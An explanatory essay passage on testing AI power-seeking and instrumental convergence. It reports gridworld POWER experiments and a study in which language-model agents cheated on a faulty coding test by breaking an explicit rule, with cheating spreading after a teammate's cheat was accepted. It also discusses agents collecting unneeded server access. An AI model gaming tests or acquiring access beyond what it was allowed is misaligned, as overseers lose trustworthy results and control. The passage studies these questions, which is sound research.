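*The Veto Variable* says that researchers have measured power-seeking in small gridworlds, and credits POWERplay, a software toolkit from Gladstone AI. The original experiments are by Gladstone AI co-founder Edouard Harris (2022). He reported that two agents with unrelated goals tend to become competitors in how they value the states along the way to their goals, and called this direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence.

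Harris measured a two-agent version of POWER, so his results describe the value of positions, not where trained agents go. He explained in a later comment that the human agent in the model learns its policy without the AI present, and the AI then learns the optimal policy against that fixed human policy. The AI therefore can't be imperfect in the way a trained agent can.

### Whether one small act leads to another

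The gradual reading would gain support if an agent that had overstepped once became more likely to do so again. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested for a similar pattern in cheating, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents wrote code for problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule.

Seven percent of the GPT-5.6 Luna agents that worked alone cheated, compared with 94% of those that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

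Vaid then gave agents a new problem with an empty team record:

| Who worked on the new problem | Cheated after an accepted cheat | Cheated after an empty record |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent, in the same conversation | 70% | 32% |
| A fresh agent with the first agent's notes | 39% | 32% |

The habit carried over strongly within a conversation but hardly at all through notes. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated on it. The models' weights didn't change, so any carryover came through the text in the agent's context.

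On the first problem in those networks, the share of cheaters rose in every round, from 11% to 30% three rounds later. The increase looks gradual when plotted for the whole group, but each agent was only choosing whether to cheat.

These measurements are of cheating, which gets one piece of work past one test and leaves the agent with no more resources than before, so the result bears on the company's agent only by analogy. If that agent's long-running conversation includes an approved request for access it didn't need, the approval might make the next such request more likely. That would give the weekly forecast a mechanism that doesn't depend on counting options. A simple check would be to restart the agent with a clean history and see whether the requests stop.

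### Agreeing with a theorem

A theorem is already established by its proof, but an experiment can test whether its assumptions hold for a trained agent. The shutdown and shortcut experiments don't test this, although their results agree with Turner and colleagues. An agent whose only goal was to finish its task would behave the same way even if most other reward functions favoured shutting down.

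An experimenter could test retargetability using the earlier office example, in which nine of the ten permanent jobs require servers. The experimenter would train ten copies of the agent in the same way, but give each copy its highest reward for a different job. If training always succeeds, nine copies will learn to get servers. If only five do, perhaps because the others never discover how to request one, training isn't retargetable enough for the nine-to-one count to apply. None of the language-model experiments described here varied training rewards in this way.

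Even a result of exactly nine out of ten would not answer Thorstad's objection, because the experimenter chose the rewards. To answer it, the company would train many copies on ordinary office work, varying only the random elements of training, and then give each copy the same simulated year. The share of copies that collected servers they didn't need would be an estimate of the probability that a forecast requires. The company could also check the logs to see whether those copies collected the servers gradually or all at once.

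A result of zero would be informative about those copies, but it wouldn't refute Turner and Tadepalli, whose expectation covers only training that is "sufficiently advanced". Their expectation can be tested only if someone specifies beforehand how advanced the training must be.
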